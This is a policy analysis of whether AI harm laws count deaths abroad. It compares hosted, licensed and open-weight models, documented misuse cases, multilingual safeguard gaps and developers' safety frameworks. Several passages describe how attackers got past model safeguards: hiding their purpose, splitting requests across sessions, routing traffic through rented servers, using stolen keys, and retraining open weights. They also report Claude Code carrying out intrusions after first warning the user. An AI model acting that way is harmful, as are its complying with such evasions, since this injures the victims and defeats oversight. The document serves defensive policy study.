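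The bill's wording gives some support to counting losses worldwide. It refers to the benefits of a model "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce", which suggests that the comparison includes foreign customers' gains. It would be odd to count their gains but not their losses. The phrase describes the model, though, so it doesn't settle whose benefits count.

Under the bill, the Commerce Department must write minimum requirements for assessments, and it could use them to settle whether losses abroad count. Its analysis of those requirements would normally follow the 2003 circular and focus on Americans. But the circular doesn't govern a private verifier's assessment of a model, so the department could still tell verifiers to count everyone's losses.

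If the department did not say whether foreign lives count, two verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. The choice would carry some risk for them, because the bill requires the department to set grounds for revoking a licence, and one of these must be that models the verifier approved did not achieve acceptable mitigation. A verifier that counted only American lives could lose its licence if officials later decided that it should also have counted the 7.9 billion people outside the United States.

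## How exported and open-weight models carry harm abroad

If attackers used a frontier model to kill 200 people in Jakarta, they could have gained access to it in at least four ways: using it over the internet on the developer's servers, running a copy licensed to a foreign firm or government, buying a version the developer offers only abroad, or downloading an open-weight model. The route affects who could have noticed the misuse and whether the developer's home regulator would hear about it.

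No publicly documented criminal or terrorist attack abroad aided by a frontier model has killed more than 50 people. The documented cases from 2025 and 2026 mostly involve stolen data, and the deadliest is a school shooting in Canada.

| Route | Who can see or stop misuse | Where victims are likely to be | Would the home regulator learn of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service used from abroad | The developer | Often the user's own country or a rival | If the developer notices and has a duty to report |
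| Model licensed to a foreign firm or government | Mainly the licensee | Where the licensee operates, or in a rival country | If the licensee tells the developer |
| Version offered only abroad | The developer, if it hosts the version | The foreign markets where it sells | If the home law covers exports |
| Open-weight model | Nobody reliably | Anywhere | Probably from police or the news |

### Hosted services

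On a hosted service, every request passes through the developer's computers, so the developer can scan requests, keep logs and close accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a group in northern Yemen used Anthropic's Claude models to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Claude's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but some got through, partly because the group hid its purpose and split the work across many sessions. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out what had gone wrong.

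Closing an account stops further help, but the user keeps what the model has already produced. The Yemeni group had built simulation tools that worked offline. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. The platform ran on other AI models on the customer's premises, so Anthropic's ban on the consultant did not disable it.

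A developer may also not know who is using its model, or from where. A Russian team building an autonomous drone swarm got around Anthropic's geographic restrictions by routing its traffic through rented servers. A hacktivist who attacked European political parties and media organisations for a month used stolen access keys, so the requests appeared to come from paying customers.

Resale can make users even harder to identify. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, Anthropic accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of secretly forwarding its customers' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as those of its own model, Kimi. Moonshot allegedly sent almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. If the accusation is right, Anthropic couldn't identify the people making these requests, and they didn't know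 that an American company's model was answering them.

The targets in Anthropic's cases were often in the user's own country or in one the user's government treats as a rival. Iranian security units used Claude to build tools for watching Iranians, and a Russian espionage group concentrated on Ukraine and other European countries. A count limited to harm in the United States would leave out the victims of both. Anthropic selected these cases because they were notable, so they don't show what share of misuse crosses a border.

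Anthropic says it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", which leaves the company much of the decision about what to share. SB 53 would probably not have required a report on most of these operations, even if the targets had been in California, because they involved no known deaths, no theft of a model's weights and no model escaping control. The public knows about them mainly because Anthropic chose to disclose them.

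### Licensed models and versions for foreign markets

A developer that licenses a model to a foreign firm or government may be unable to see most of how people use it, because a licensee that runs the model on its own computers keeps the logs. The contract can require audits, incident reports or a way to shut the model down, but a foreign intelligence service is unlikely to accept many of these terms. Export controls may apply to some of these deals, but they govern the transfer, not what the licensee does afterwards.

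The Mali platform gives some idea of how a government might use a model it controls. The consultant designed it to avoid a legal requirement to get a court order, and it could produce an intelligence file on any phone number in the country. Anthropic doesn't say which model the platform ran on. An outside developer would have had little chance of seeing the files or stopping the service from producing them, whether the service had licensed the model or downloaded it.

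A licensee can also build its own product on the model and sell it to others. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, note that the builders of a base model may not know how others will adapt it or for what purpose. They argue that spreading development and deployment over many companies makes responsibility harder to assign. If the Jakarta attackers had used an Indonesian company's assistant, built on an American model, the Indonesian company might hold the only record of their conversations. SB 53 requires the frontier developer to report, but that developer might not know about the conversations.

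A developer might offer a version of its model only abroad, with a different language, price or set of safeguards from the domestic version. Such a version is easier to monitor if the developer hosts it, but the home country's law may not cover it. SB 53 would cover it, because selling to foreigners counts as deployment, but China's measures would not. New York's RAISE Act requires some link to the state, so it could leave out a version that a company built in California and sold only in Indonesia.

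A territorial limit would matter most for such a version. Its users would all be abroad, and so would most of the people they could harm with a gun, a bomb or a nerve agent. A developer could sell it for years with almost no chance that a local attack by its users would add to the national count. None of the documented cases below involved such a version, so for now the problem is in how the law is designed.

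### Why open-weight models are the hardest case

A developer can't reverse the release of an open-weight model because, as Bengio and colleagues explain, nobody can recall all the copies once people have downloaded the weights. Platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which deters casual users, but anyone with a copy can keep it or post it elsewhere. A company that hosts its model can correct a flaw for every user at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version, which the people most likely to misuse the flaw have no reason to install.

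Safeguards are also easier to remove. Someone with the weights can retrain the model on examples of harmful answers until it stops refusing, or delete the separate code that blocks dangerous requests. The modified model then runs on the user's own computer or on a rented one, and the developer receives no logs.

The user, the computer and the victims can all be in different countries. Suppose a developer in Norland publishes a model's weights. A group in Estmark downloads them, removes the safeguards and runs the model in a data centre in a third country. The group then uses the model's advice to kill 200 people in Suderland. Suderland's police can examine the scene, Estmark's can arrest the group, and the third country can seize the computer. Norland has authority over the developer, but the developer may know only what the news reports about the attack.

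Whether a model is hosted or open-weight affects the evidence left after an attack as well as the chance of preventing it. American definitions require the developer's model to "materially contribute" to the harm. If the attackers used a hosted service, a court can order the developer to produce their conversations. If they used an open-weight model, the only record may be on their own computer, and they may have destroyed it. Investigators could then find it hard to show which model the group used, let alone how much it helped.

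Counting foreign deaths would therefore help less with open-weight models than with hosted ones. If SB 53 covers the Suderland attack, a Californian developer that learned of its model's role would have to report it. The state could use the report when examining the developer's next release, but nobody could withdraw the model. Emergency orders under the proposed FRONTIER Act have the same weakness, since an order could stop the developer from distributing more copies but couldn't affect those already abroad.

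There are still good reasons to publish weights. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and Bengio and colleagues note that open release lets people without that money study and adapt models, for example to languages that large companies neglect. Users can also keep sensitive data on their own machines. Many people who would like to misuse a model lack the skill to remove its safeguards.

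Some protections remain in every copy of a model, whichever country it ends up in. Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model learns less harmful knowledge. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that this can prevent harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may also remove useful abilities. When OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, it reported that versions retrained for harm had not reached its thresholds for high capability. But such protections are difficult to test, and a developer that has overestimated them cannot take the model back.

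Developers and governments often judge an open release by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to that from existing models and other technologies. Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of small increases can add up to a large one. In the United States, the FRONTIER Act might not cover such increases because it would count help with a weapon only if that help "is not publicly available". A developer could argue that once one open-weight model can give certain advice, the advice is publicly available and later models that give it fall outside the definition. The state laws are less open to this argument because they refer to expert-level assistance and exclude public information only if it is available from a source other than a foundation model.

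### Chinese and American open-weight models in 2026

Chinese companies now make the best open-weight models, which are some months behind the leading closed models. The change began in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, which matched OpenAI's o1 on several tests. By August 2025, Alibaba's Qwen models ranked highest among open-weight models on Chatbot Arena, a popular comparison site. American companies still compete. Meta has published several generations of Llama, and in August 2025 OpenAI released its first open-weight language models since 2019.

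People around the world use Chinese and American models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) examines model downloads from Hugging Face. According to press reports on the study, Chinese developers accounted for about 17% of downloads in the year to August 2025, and American developers for about 16%. Downloads are a crude measure of use, because one company may download a model thousands of times automatically while another downloads it once and serves millions of people. They also don't show where anyone runs the model.

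China's lead in open-weight models limits what any American harm definition can achieve. If the Jakarta attackers had used a model from DeepSeek or Alibaba, California could count all 200 deaths and still have no practical way to make the developer report them. China's measures would impose no specific duty either. Removing a territorial limit from American law helps only when that law can reach the developer, which is less often true for open-weight models than it was in 2024.

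The abilities of closed American models may also reach open-weight models through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers. According to The Next Web, Anthropic alleges that seven Chinese laboratories covertly did this with Claude, and it attributes more than 23 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Moonshot. Beijing has rejected similar American accusations. Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi models, so if the allegation is correct, some of Claude's abilities may now be available for download without Anthropic having chosen to release them. A copied model may lack some of the original's abilities, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how much Moonshot gained from them.

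### Documented cases from 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against organisations in several countries. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations within a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services. Claude did much of the work itself, including searching for weak points, helping break into networks, deciding which data to take and studying the victims' finances to set a ransom. The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000, and were occasionally higher. If all 17 victims had paid $500,000, the total would have been $8.5 million, less than 1% of the $1 billion property threshold in the American laws.

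A more sophisticated campaign followed in September. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations worldwide, including government agencies, banks and chemical manufacturers, and Claude performed most of the operations, according to BISI's *Anthropic AI cyberattacks*. Only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded (Qasim, *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign*, 2025). The main evidence for Claude's role in both campaigns comes from Anthropic, which had the logs but also an interest in how the public saw its response.

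The first public evidence in the Mexican case came from Gambit Security, an Israeli company, rather than from the developer. Gambit reported in February 2026 that hackers had used AI to break into Mexican government systems. They took 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records, according to Claims Journal (2026). Mexico has about 128.5 million people, so that figure can't be a count of individual victims. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* reports that the campaign reached nine government agencies between December 2025 and mid-February 2026, and that the hackers used an OpenAI model as well as Claude Code.

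Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* quotes research saying that Claude first warned the user about malicious intent but later complied and ran thousands of commands on government networks. Anthropic investigated Gambit's findings and banned the accounts, which supports the main claim that Claude was involved. The scale is less certain, because early accounts described one unknown user and about a month of activity, while later ones described a small group and two and a half months. The reports don't mention any deaths or injuries.

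The shooting at Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, is the clearest case with deaths. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that on February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed two family members at home and then six people at the local secondary school. The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) reports that another 27 people were injured. The total of 35 victims is below the American threshold even if every injury was serious.

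OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025, but the shooter opened another. The company did not alert the police, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for this. British Columbia's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI's reviewers had recommended telling the police and that the company's leaders refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). No court has yet tested that claim.

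It is also unproven that ChatGPT contributed to the deaths. According to CP24, the magazine *Mother Jones* reported that the chatbot had helped the shooter improve an ammunition device and get around its safeguards. On December 3, a federal judge in California ordered most of the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT to be released on December 8, but those about weapons and explosives will stay sealed for now. The conversations could show what ChatGPT told the shooter, but it is harder to establish whether the shooting would have happened without it.

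The case shows that a foreign government may learn little by itself. British Columbia asked OpenAI for the conversations and OpenAI refused, so the province sued in California. OpenAI wanted the victims' cases tried in British Columbia because the shooting involved that province's police, schools and gun laws. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, replied that the decision not to warn the police had been made in the United States. Their disagreement resembles the one over harm definitions that are silent on location, where the answer depends on whether the law is mainly about the developer's conduct or the place of the injury.

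None of these cases would have met the American definition of a catastrophic risk even if the victims had been in the United States. The cyberattacks caused no known deaths and no proven property damage near $1 billion. The shooting had too few victims, and even 60 deaths wouldn't have qualified, because a gun isn't one of the listed weapons and a human did the killing. So a territorial limit isn't why any of these events went uncounted. The cases show that people abroad use American models for serious crimes, and that the models' developers often have the best evidence.

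### Where past attacks have happened

The University of Maryland's Global Terrorism Database lists more than 200,000 attacks between 1970 and 2020. Several hundred of them killed more than 50 people. Counting each coordinated attack once, only about ten attacks of that size took place in the United States or in countries that belonged to the EU or its predecessor. They include the bombings in Bologna (1980), Oklahoma City (1995) and Madrid (2004), the September 11 attacks (2001), and the attacks in Paris (2015) and Nice (2016). On this rough count, well over 90% of attacks of that size happened elsewhere.

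That is at least as high as the share we would expect if attacks were distributed in proportion to population, which is about 90% outside both. The largest attacks since 2020 also fit the pattern, including the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023 and the attack on a Moscow concert hall in March 2024.

The database covers attacks by non-state groups and individuals, so it leaves out massacres by governments. Its compilers rely largely on media reports, which were sparser in earlier decades and in remote places, and it has no complete data for 1993 because the original records were lost. It sometimes splits a coordinated attack into several entries, which can leave each one below 50 deaths. Counting serious injuries, as the American laws do, would also bring in more Western attacks, such as the 2017 Manchester concert bombing, which killed 22 people but injured hundreds.

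Past attacks are an imperfect guide to AI-assisted ones because many of the deadliest happened during wars and insurgencies in countries such as Iraq, Afghanistan and Nigeria, where armed groups already had fighters, guns and explosives. Such groups may gain little from a frontier model. A model could be more useful to a small group with a laboratory but no expert chemist, and such groups may be more common in rich countries. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground in 1995, had money, equipment and trained scientists in one of the world's richest cities. The record of past attacks makes it unwise to assume that AI-assisted attacks will happen mainly in the developer's country, but it is not enough to predict how often they will happen abroad.

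### NotPetya and harm that spreads

Some attacks that begin abroad spread to other countries. On June 27, 2017, Russian military hackers released NotPetya, malicious software that made infected computers unusable. They aimed it at Ukraine by hiding it in an update to M.E.Doc, a program that many businesses there used for their taxes. The software then copied itself between computers without further instructions. Within hours, it spread from the Ukrainian offices of multinational companies to their networks in other countries.

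The White House later put the worldwide damage at about $10 billion. Andy Greenberg's *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (2018), published in *Wired*, lists losses of $870 million at the American drug company Merck, $400 million at FedEx and $188 million at the food company Mondelez. The Danish shipping company Maersk lost up to $300 million, and the French manufacturer Saint-Gobain lost $384 million. NotPetya did not use AI, but a similar attack carried out by a model without human oversight would be one of the acts listed in the American definitions.

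NotPetya caused $10 billion in total damage, so a country would need more than 10% of the losses to pass a threshold of $1 billion. The three American companies lost about $1.46 billion, or nearly 15%, so the attack might have crossed the threshold in the United States even under a territorial limit. The result depends on how a regulator locates the losses. FedEx's losses arose at TNT Express, its European subsidiary, and excluding them reduces the total to $1.06 billion. If a tenth of that came from lost sales or damaged computers abroad, the American total would be below $1 billion.

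Maersk's losses alone would fall well short of the same threshold in Denmark, as would Saint-Gobain's in France. Other companies in both countries also had losses, but the example shows how an attack can do ten times the required damage worldwide and still meet the threshold in few countries. If a foreign attack spreads, a definition with a territorial limit is more likely to cover it, but still might not.

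Most cyberattacks don't spread in this way. The hackers who broke into Mexican government systems chose their targets and took data from them, and Americans would have known about it only from reading the news. A self-spreading attack is also harder to control, and NotPetya even damaged companies in Russia. That risk may discourage attackers who want money or secrets.

A contagious disease can spread further than software because it needs no shared network. If attackers released an engineered virus in Jakarta, infected passengers could reach Los Angeles before anyone had identified the outbreak. American casualties would probably pass 50 eventually, so a territorial limit would delay when the attack counted but might not exclude it. A good quarantine or a virus that spread poorly could still keep the American count low.

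Not all biological weapons are contagious. Anthrax rarely spreads between people, so an anthrax attack in Jakarta would mostly harm people who were there, as would a shooting or a chemical release. The sarin attack in Tokyo killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands, but nobody outside the city was exposed to the gas. The American definitions list chemical and biological weapons together, but a law with a territorial limit would probably miss a foreign sarin attack and eventually count one with a highly contagious virus.

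## Why duties to assess risk in advance narrow the gap

A law with a territorial limit could exclude a nerve agent attack on Jakarta from its casualty count and still help to prevent it. Developers assess a model before anyone knows where an attack would happen, and a model that could help someone kill hundreds of people in Jakarta could usually help someone do the same in Los Angeles. A developer worried only about Los Angeles must therefore examine the same capability. This argument closes much of the gap for duties to assess risk in advance, but it depends on safeguards working equally well in every country, which they sometimes don't.

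### The same capability in every city

The objection has four steps:

1. A law with a territorial limit makes a developer assess whether its model could help kill more than 50 people at home.
2. The answer depends mainly on what the model can do, such as guide someone with little training through making a nerve agent. The chemistry is the same in every country.
3. If the model has this ability, the developer adds safeguards. It might train the model to refuse such requests or run a filter that blocks them.
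4. The safeguards apply to every user, including those who would attack another country.

People in Jakarta then get protection as a side effect. The third step is partly voluntary, because SB 53 sets no maximum level of risk. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that whether someone can misuse a model to build a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards and testing. If so, a law that only requires an assessment protects foreigners about as well as residents, and may not protect either group well.

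The fourth step is supported by more than convenience. Even a developer that cared only about American deaths would have reasons to restrict foreign users, who could travel to the United States, attack American computers from abroad or release a virus that spread there. Users can also hide their location, as the Russian drone team in Anthropic's report did. If a developer offered Indonesians a version with weaker safeguards, Americans would probably find a way to use it.

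Two decisions in 2026 protected people everywhere without anyone having to predict a target. In August, OpenAI concluded from tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). In November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). A pause keeps a model from the general public in Indonesia as well as in the United States.

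### What developers' own frameworks cover

Most large developers already organise their safety policies around capabilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve company policies and lists capability thresholds, which are abilities that would pose a severe risk and so require new safeguards, as a common element. The table covers four American developers and Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute that trains its own models.

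| Policy | Main dangers | Scale of harm | Wording on place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Existential threats or global destabilisation | Weighs benefits and costs for "the world at large" |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; manipulation; loss of control | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage | None in the definition |
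| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | None in the definition |
| Google, *Frontier Safety Framework* | Same weapons as above, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated research, misalignment | "Severe" harm, with a lower tier for "significant" harm | None |
| Meta, *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, loss of control | For cyberattacks, "large-scale casualties" or significant financial loss | One fraud scenario mentions "global victims" |
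| Shanghai AI Laboratory, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, loss of control | "Red lines" for intolerable risk | Considers the deployment environment |

None of these policies defines its harms as domestic. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's published framework under SB 53, repeats the law's figures without adding a location. If OpenAI's lawyers thought the law counted only deaths in California, they might have had a reason to add one, but a company could also leave it out because the distinction seemed unimportant.

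Some of the companies' own thresholds are far above 50 deaths. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI (2026) calls this older policy the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* applies parts of the policy to meet legal requirements.

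Anthropic similarly keeps its own policy separate from the compliance framework it publishes for SB 53. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and explicitly does not adopt any law's definition. The policy's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons concerns events at least as bad as COVID-19, which has killed about seven million people by official counts.

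An attack that killed 200 people would fall below these higher bars in Los Angeles as well as in Jakarta, so the bars don't create a territorial gap. In practice, they may not exclude the attack, because developers test what a model can do. One of OpenAI's thresholds is whether a model can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, which doesn't depend on how many people the novice wants to kill.

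Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) deals with smaller attacks more directly. Version 3.1, from April 2026, added a tier for models that could help people with low or medium resources carry out attacks causing "significant but not severe harm". Google doesn't define "significant" or "severe" numerically, but this lower tier seems to fit the Jakarta attack.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers only outcomes that are plausible, catastrophic, impossible to achieve in the same way without general-purpose AI, and either immediate or irreversible. Meta uses other processes to handle harms that unfold gradually. The framework's chemical and biological outcomes include the spread of known "medium-impact" weapons to people with low or moderate skill, a description that would also cover a nerve agent attack.

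Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2025 framework, written with the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI, analyses a risk by its deployment environment, the source of the threat and the capability that enables it. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) notes that the framework requires developers to test for extreme-risk capabilities before release, and finds a similar approach in the United States, the EU and the United Arab Emirates. The commentary argues for international cooperation because some outcomes would be catastrophic for all the major powers at once. An attack on one city would not be, but the tests the commentary recommends would still detect many of the abilities the attackers need.

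### From capability to probability

To complete an assessment, a developer that finds a dangerous capability must also decide how much risk remains after it adds safeguards, and whether to accept that risk. A territorial limit can matter again at this stage, because an attack at home is less likely than an attack somewhere in the world.

Suppose a model, with its safeguards in place, adds a 1-in-1,000 annual chance of an attack that kills more than 50 people somewhere in the world. The developer's limit is 1 in 10,000, so the model fails. If the developer counts only attacks in the United States and assumes targets are spread in proportion to population, the chance falls to about 1 in 24,000 and the model passes. By counting only US attacks, the developer would accept a worldwide risk of up to about 1 in 420. If it counted only attacks in California, it would accept almost 1 in 48.

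The capability is the same in all three calculations, so the objection works better when a law or policy is based on whether a model can do something dangerous than when it is based on how likely harm is. SB 53 covers only material risks, and a developer could argue that a domestic risk of 1 in 24,000 is not material.

Company policies are compatible with this argument but do not endorse it. OpenAI considers the scale and probability of harm when it decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Google considers the likelihood and consequences of misuse. Both describe these judgements in words instead of numerical limits, and neither tells staff to exclude foreign victims.

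### Models and safeguards for particular markets

A developer that sold an assistant only in Indonesia could tell an American regulator that few of its users were likely to attack the United States. A test of capability alone would still reveal the danger, but an estimate of domestic risk might not.

The companies' own policies mostly cover such a model. Google assesses a new frontier model before its first external deployment, meaning any release outside Google, so a launch only in Indonesia would count. It exempts some low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. Google also treats small, private deployments as potentially much less risky than large or public ones. That makes sense for a trial with 100 known chemists, but under a territorial limit a developer could use similar reasoning to treat a foreign market of 100 million people as safe.

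Safeguards can also differ between users of the same model. In October 2024, Anthropic planned to apply its standard safeguards to general access and adjust them for partners that passed a review, according to its policy history (Anthropic, 2026). The review would consider whether the partner was trustworthy and its use beneficial, not simply which country it was in. The plan was non-binding, but it is fairly good evidence that a large developer can design safeguards around risk instead of nationality.

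Companies do introduce some other safety measures in certain countries first. When Meta announced parental controls for its AI characters in October 2025, it planned to start in English in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. Filters that block help with weapons are easier to apply worldwide than these child-welfare controls, because they don't depend on local rules about parents and children.

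Social media's record is a stronger reason to worry about monitoring. Reuters reported in 2018 that only two people reviewing problematic posts at Facebook in early 2015 could speak Burmese. Facebook later accepted that it had not done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar, where soldiers killed thousands of Rohingya in 2017. In 2021, *The New York Times* reported on internal documents showing that the company devoted 87% of its budget for classifying misinformation to the United States, although North Americans made up about 10% of its daily users. Facebook replied that the figure excluded its outside fact-checkers, most of whom worked elsewhere.

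An AI developer can automate more of this work than Facebook could, and one filter can work in many languages. But people still investigate the cases that the filter flags. An investigator who knows no Indonesian might struggle to tell whether a message refers to a real place, a political group or a joke. If a law counted only domestic harm, a developer would have less reason to hire investigators who know Indonesian.

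When a foreign company or government runs the model itself, many safeguards depend on its cooperation. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of a trained model. The technology behind fifteen of them is already commercially available, but these methods are reliable only if the organisation running the model cooperates and its users have low or medium ability. None is adequate against a capable state running the model. Ansari assigned the ratings alone, but a second person who checked seven of them agreed exactly on five and differed by one step on the other two. As with open-weight models, retraining can also remove built-in safeguards.

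### Safeguards in other languages

Language can weaken the side effect even when a developer applies the same safeguards everywhere. Developers have more English text for training and testing safeguards, so a model that reliably refuses a dangerous request in English may refuse it less reliably in another language. If a safeguard stops 99% of dangerous requests in English and 90% in Indonesian, the share that gets through is ten times as high in Indonesian.

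Early studies found much larger differences. In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, with harmful requests in several languages. When they combined the results for languages with little training data, GPT-4 gave harmful help for 79% of the requests, compared with less than 1% in English. Deng and colleagues found that year that models were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in such languages as in widely used ones. Developers have since replaced those models and improved their safeguards, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

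More recent tests still find differences. In 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies that test AI, published a joint test, led by Singapore, of two open-weight models in ten languages: English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The more than 6,000 newly translated prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and resistance to attempts to get around safeguards. An AI system and human reviewers both judged the answers.

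The safeguards varied in strength by language and type of harm, and tended to be somewhat weaker in other languages than in English. The AI judge and the human reviewers also disagreed more in some cases than in others, which matters for a developer's assessment because an automated test can make a model look safer in a language than it is. However, the institutes mainly wanted to improve their testing methods, and they did not test the leading closed models. None of the five categories was specifically about chemical or biological weapons, so the exercise gives only indirect evidence about the Jakarta attack.

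*LinguaSafe* (2025), a set of about 45,000 test items in 12 languages from Hungarian to Malay, similarly showed that models' safety varied considerably between languages, even between those with similar amounts of training data. A developer therefore can't assume that good results in one widely used language will carry over to another. A 2025 review by Yong and colleagues of nearly 300 research papers found that work on language model safety still focused heavily on English.

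A gap in the languages tested can hide domestic risks as well as foreign ones. More than a fifth of Americans speak a language other than English at home, and in California more than 40% do. A careful assessment of domestic risk should therefore include at least Spanish, Chinese, Tagalog and Vietnamese. It might leave out Kiswahili or Telugu because fewer residents speak them, but a resident who wanted to misuse a model could write to it in either. The territorial limit weakens the incentive to test these languages but doesn't remove it.

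### Dangers that depend on local conditions

The second step of the objection depends on a capability being equally dangerous everywhere. That is roughly true of making a nerve agent, but the harm after a release varies more from place to place because hospitals differ in how quickly they can identify the poison and treat people.

Suppose an attack that exposes 1,000 people would kill or seriously injure 40 of them in a city with plenty of antidote and intensive care beds, but 150 in a city short of both. A developer that modelled only the first city would put the attack below a threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, even though it would exceed that threshold in the second. Lower thresholds would reduce this problem, as would testing only whether the model could help someone make the agent.

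Cyberattacks vary more from place to place because they exploit particular systems. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the highest level of cyber capability involves attacks on "hardened" targets without human help, and the middle level includes automated attacks on "reasonably hardened" ones. A model might fail against a well-defended American power company but succeed against a foreign one that had not updated its software for years. In 2022, ransomware attacks on more than two dozen public bodies led Costa Rica to declare a national emergency. The attackers did not need a frontier model, and a model too weak to attack a hardened target might still help the next group.

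Meta's wording is better suited to this problem. One of Meta's scenarios involves an attack on a system whose security is typical "for that class of environment". A developer could treat a rural hospital in a poor country as belonging to a separate class, but it could also group all hospitals together and test against an American one.

Google recommends less strict protection than it otherwise might for the weights of models with dangerous cyber abilities, partly because automated defence and social adaptation could limit the damage from a theft. Countries with few security specialists may adapt more slowly and may hear about a danger later. GCSP describes a June 2026 executive order under which US agencies were to design a voluntary scheme giving the government up to 30 days of access to certain models before release. If officials used that time to warn American utilities, a utility in Jakarta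 could still be unprepared on the day of release.

Old infrastructure is not always easier to attack. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine, and engineers restored it within hours by operating equipment by hand. A more automated grid might have taken longer to recover. Because local conditions differ, a domestic assessment can overstate the risk in other countries as well as understate it, and the developer would need to look at systems abroad to know which.

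### How much of the gap survives under each duty

The table assumes a law that counts only American casualties and a developer that does no more than the law requires.

| Duty | How much of the gap survives |
|---|---|
| Test a model for dangerous capabilities | Little for chemical and biological weapons; more for cyberattacks on weaker systems abroad |
| Decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable | Potentially most of it, because the developer could accept about 24 times as much worldwide risk |
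| Apply safeguards and monitor use | Some, depending on the language, the market and who runs the model |
| Respond to an imminent threat | Most of it, if the evidence points to a target abroad |
| Report deaths that have already happened | All of it for an attack confined to another country |

The important difference is whether anyone knows where the harm will occur, which usually but not always depends on timing. An emergency order aims to prevent future harm, but if officials learn of a plot against Jakarta, they already know that the expected victims are abroad. A theft of model weights has already happened, but nobody may know where the thieves will use them, so it should concern a domestic regulator even under a strict territorial limit.

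Duties to report incidents can also affect later risk assessments. When Google judges the remaining risk from a model, it considers how often related events have happened and how severe they were. Other developers and regulators can also learn from past attacks, but only if they hear about them. If nobody had to report the Jakarta attack, a developer assessing its next model for use in Los Angeles might not know that someone had already used a similar model to make a nerve agent.

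## Which deadly risks abroad remain unregulated

An attack that kills 200 people in Jakarta is a crime in Indonesia, whether or not American law counts those deaths. The gaps are mostly in the duties of the company that supplied the model and of the government that supervises that company. At least four kinds of deadly harm could escape regulation in the company's home country, but only one would do so mainly because the law counts only casualties within that country.

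### Four ways to escape a home regulator

**Models sold only abroad.** Suppose a company trains a frontier model in Paris and sells it only in Indonesia. The AI Act essentially applies only to models on the EU market, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), although some lawyers argue for a wider reach. The company would probably have no duties under the Act even if its model helped to kill thousands of people. Because this territorial limit depends on where the model is sold, counting deaths worldwide would not bring the company under the Act. California's law, by contrast, covers a Californian company's sales abroad.

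**Open weights in states with little capacity to respond.** In July 2026, the British and American government institutes that test AI assessed Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the model completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The best closed models succeeded six or seven times in ten, with their system-level safeguards switched off for the test. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

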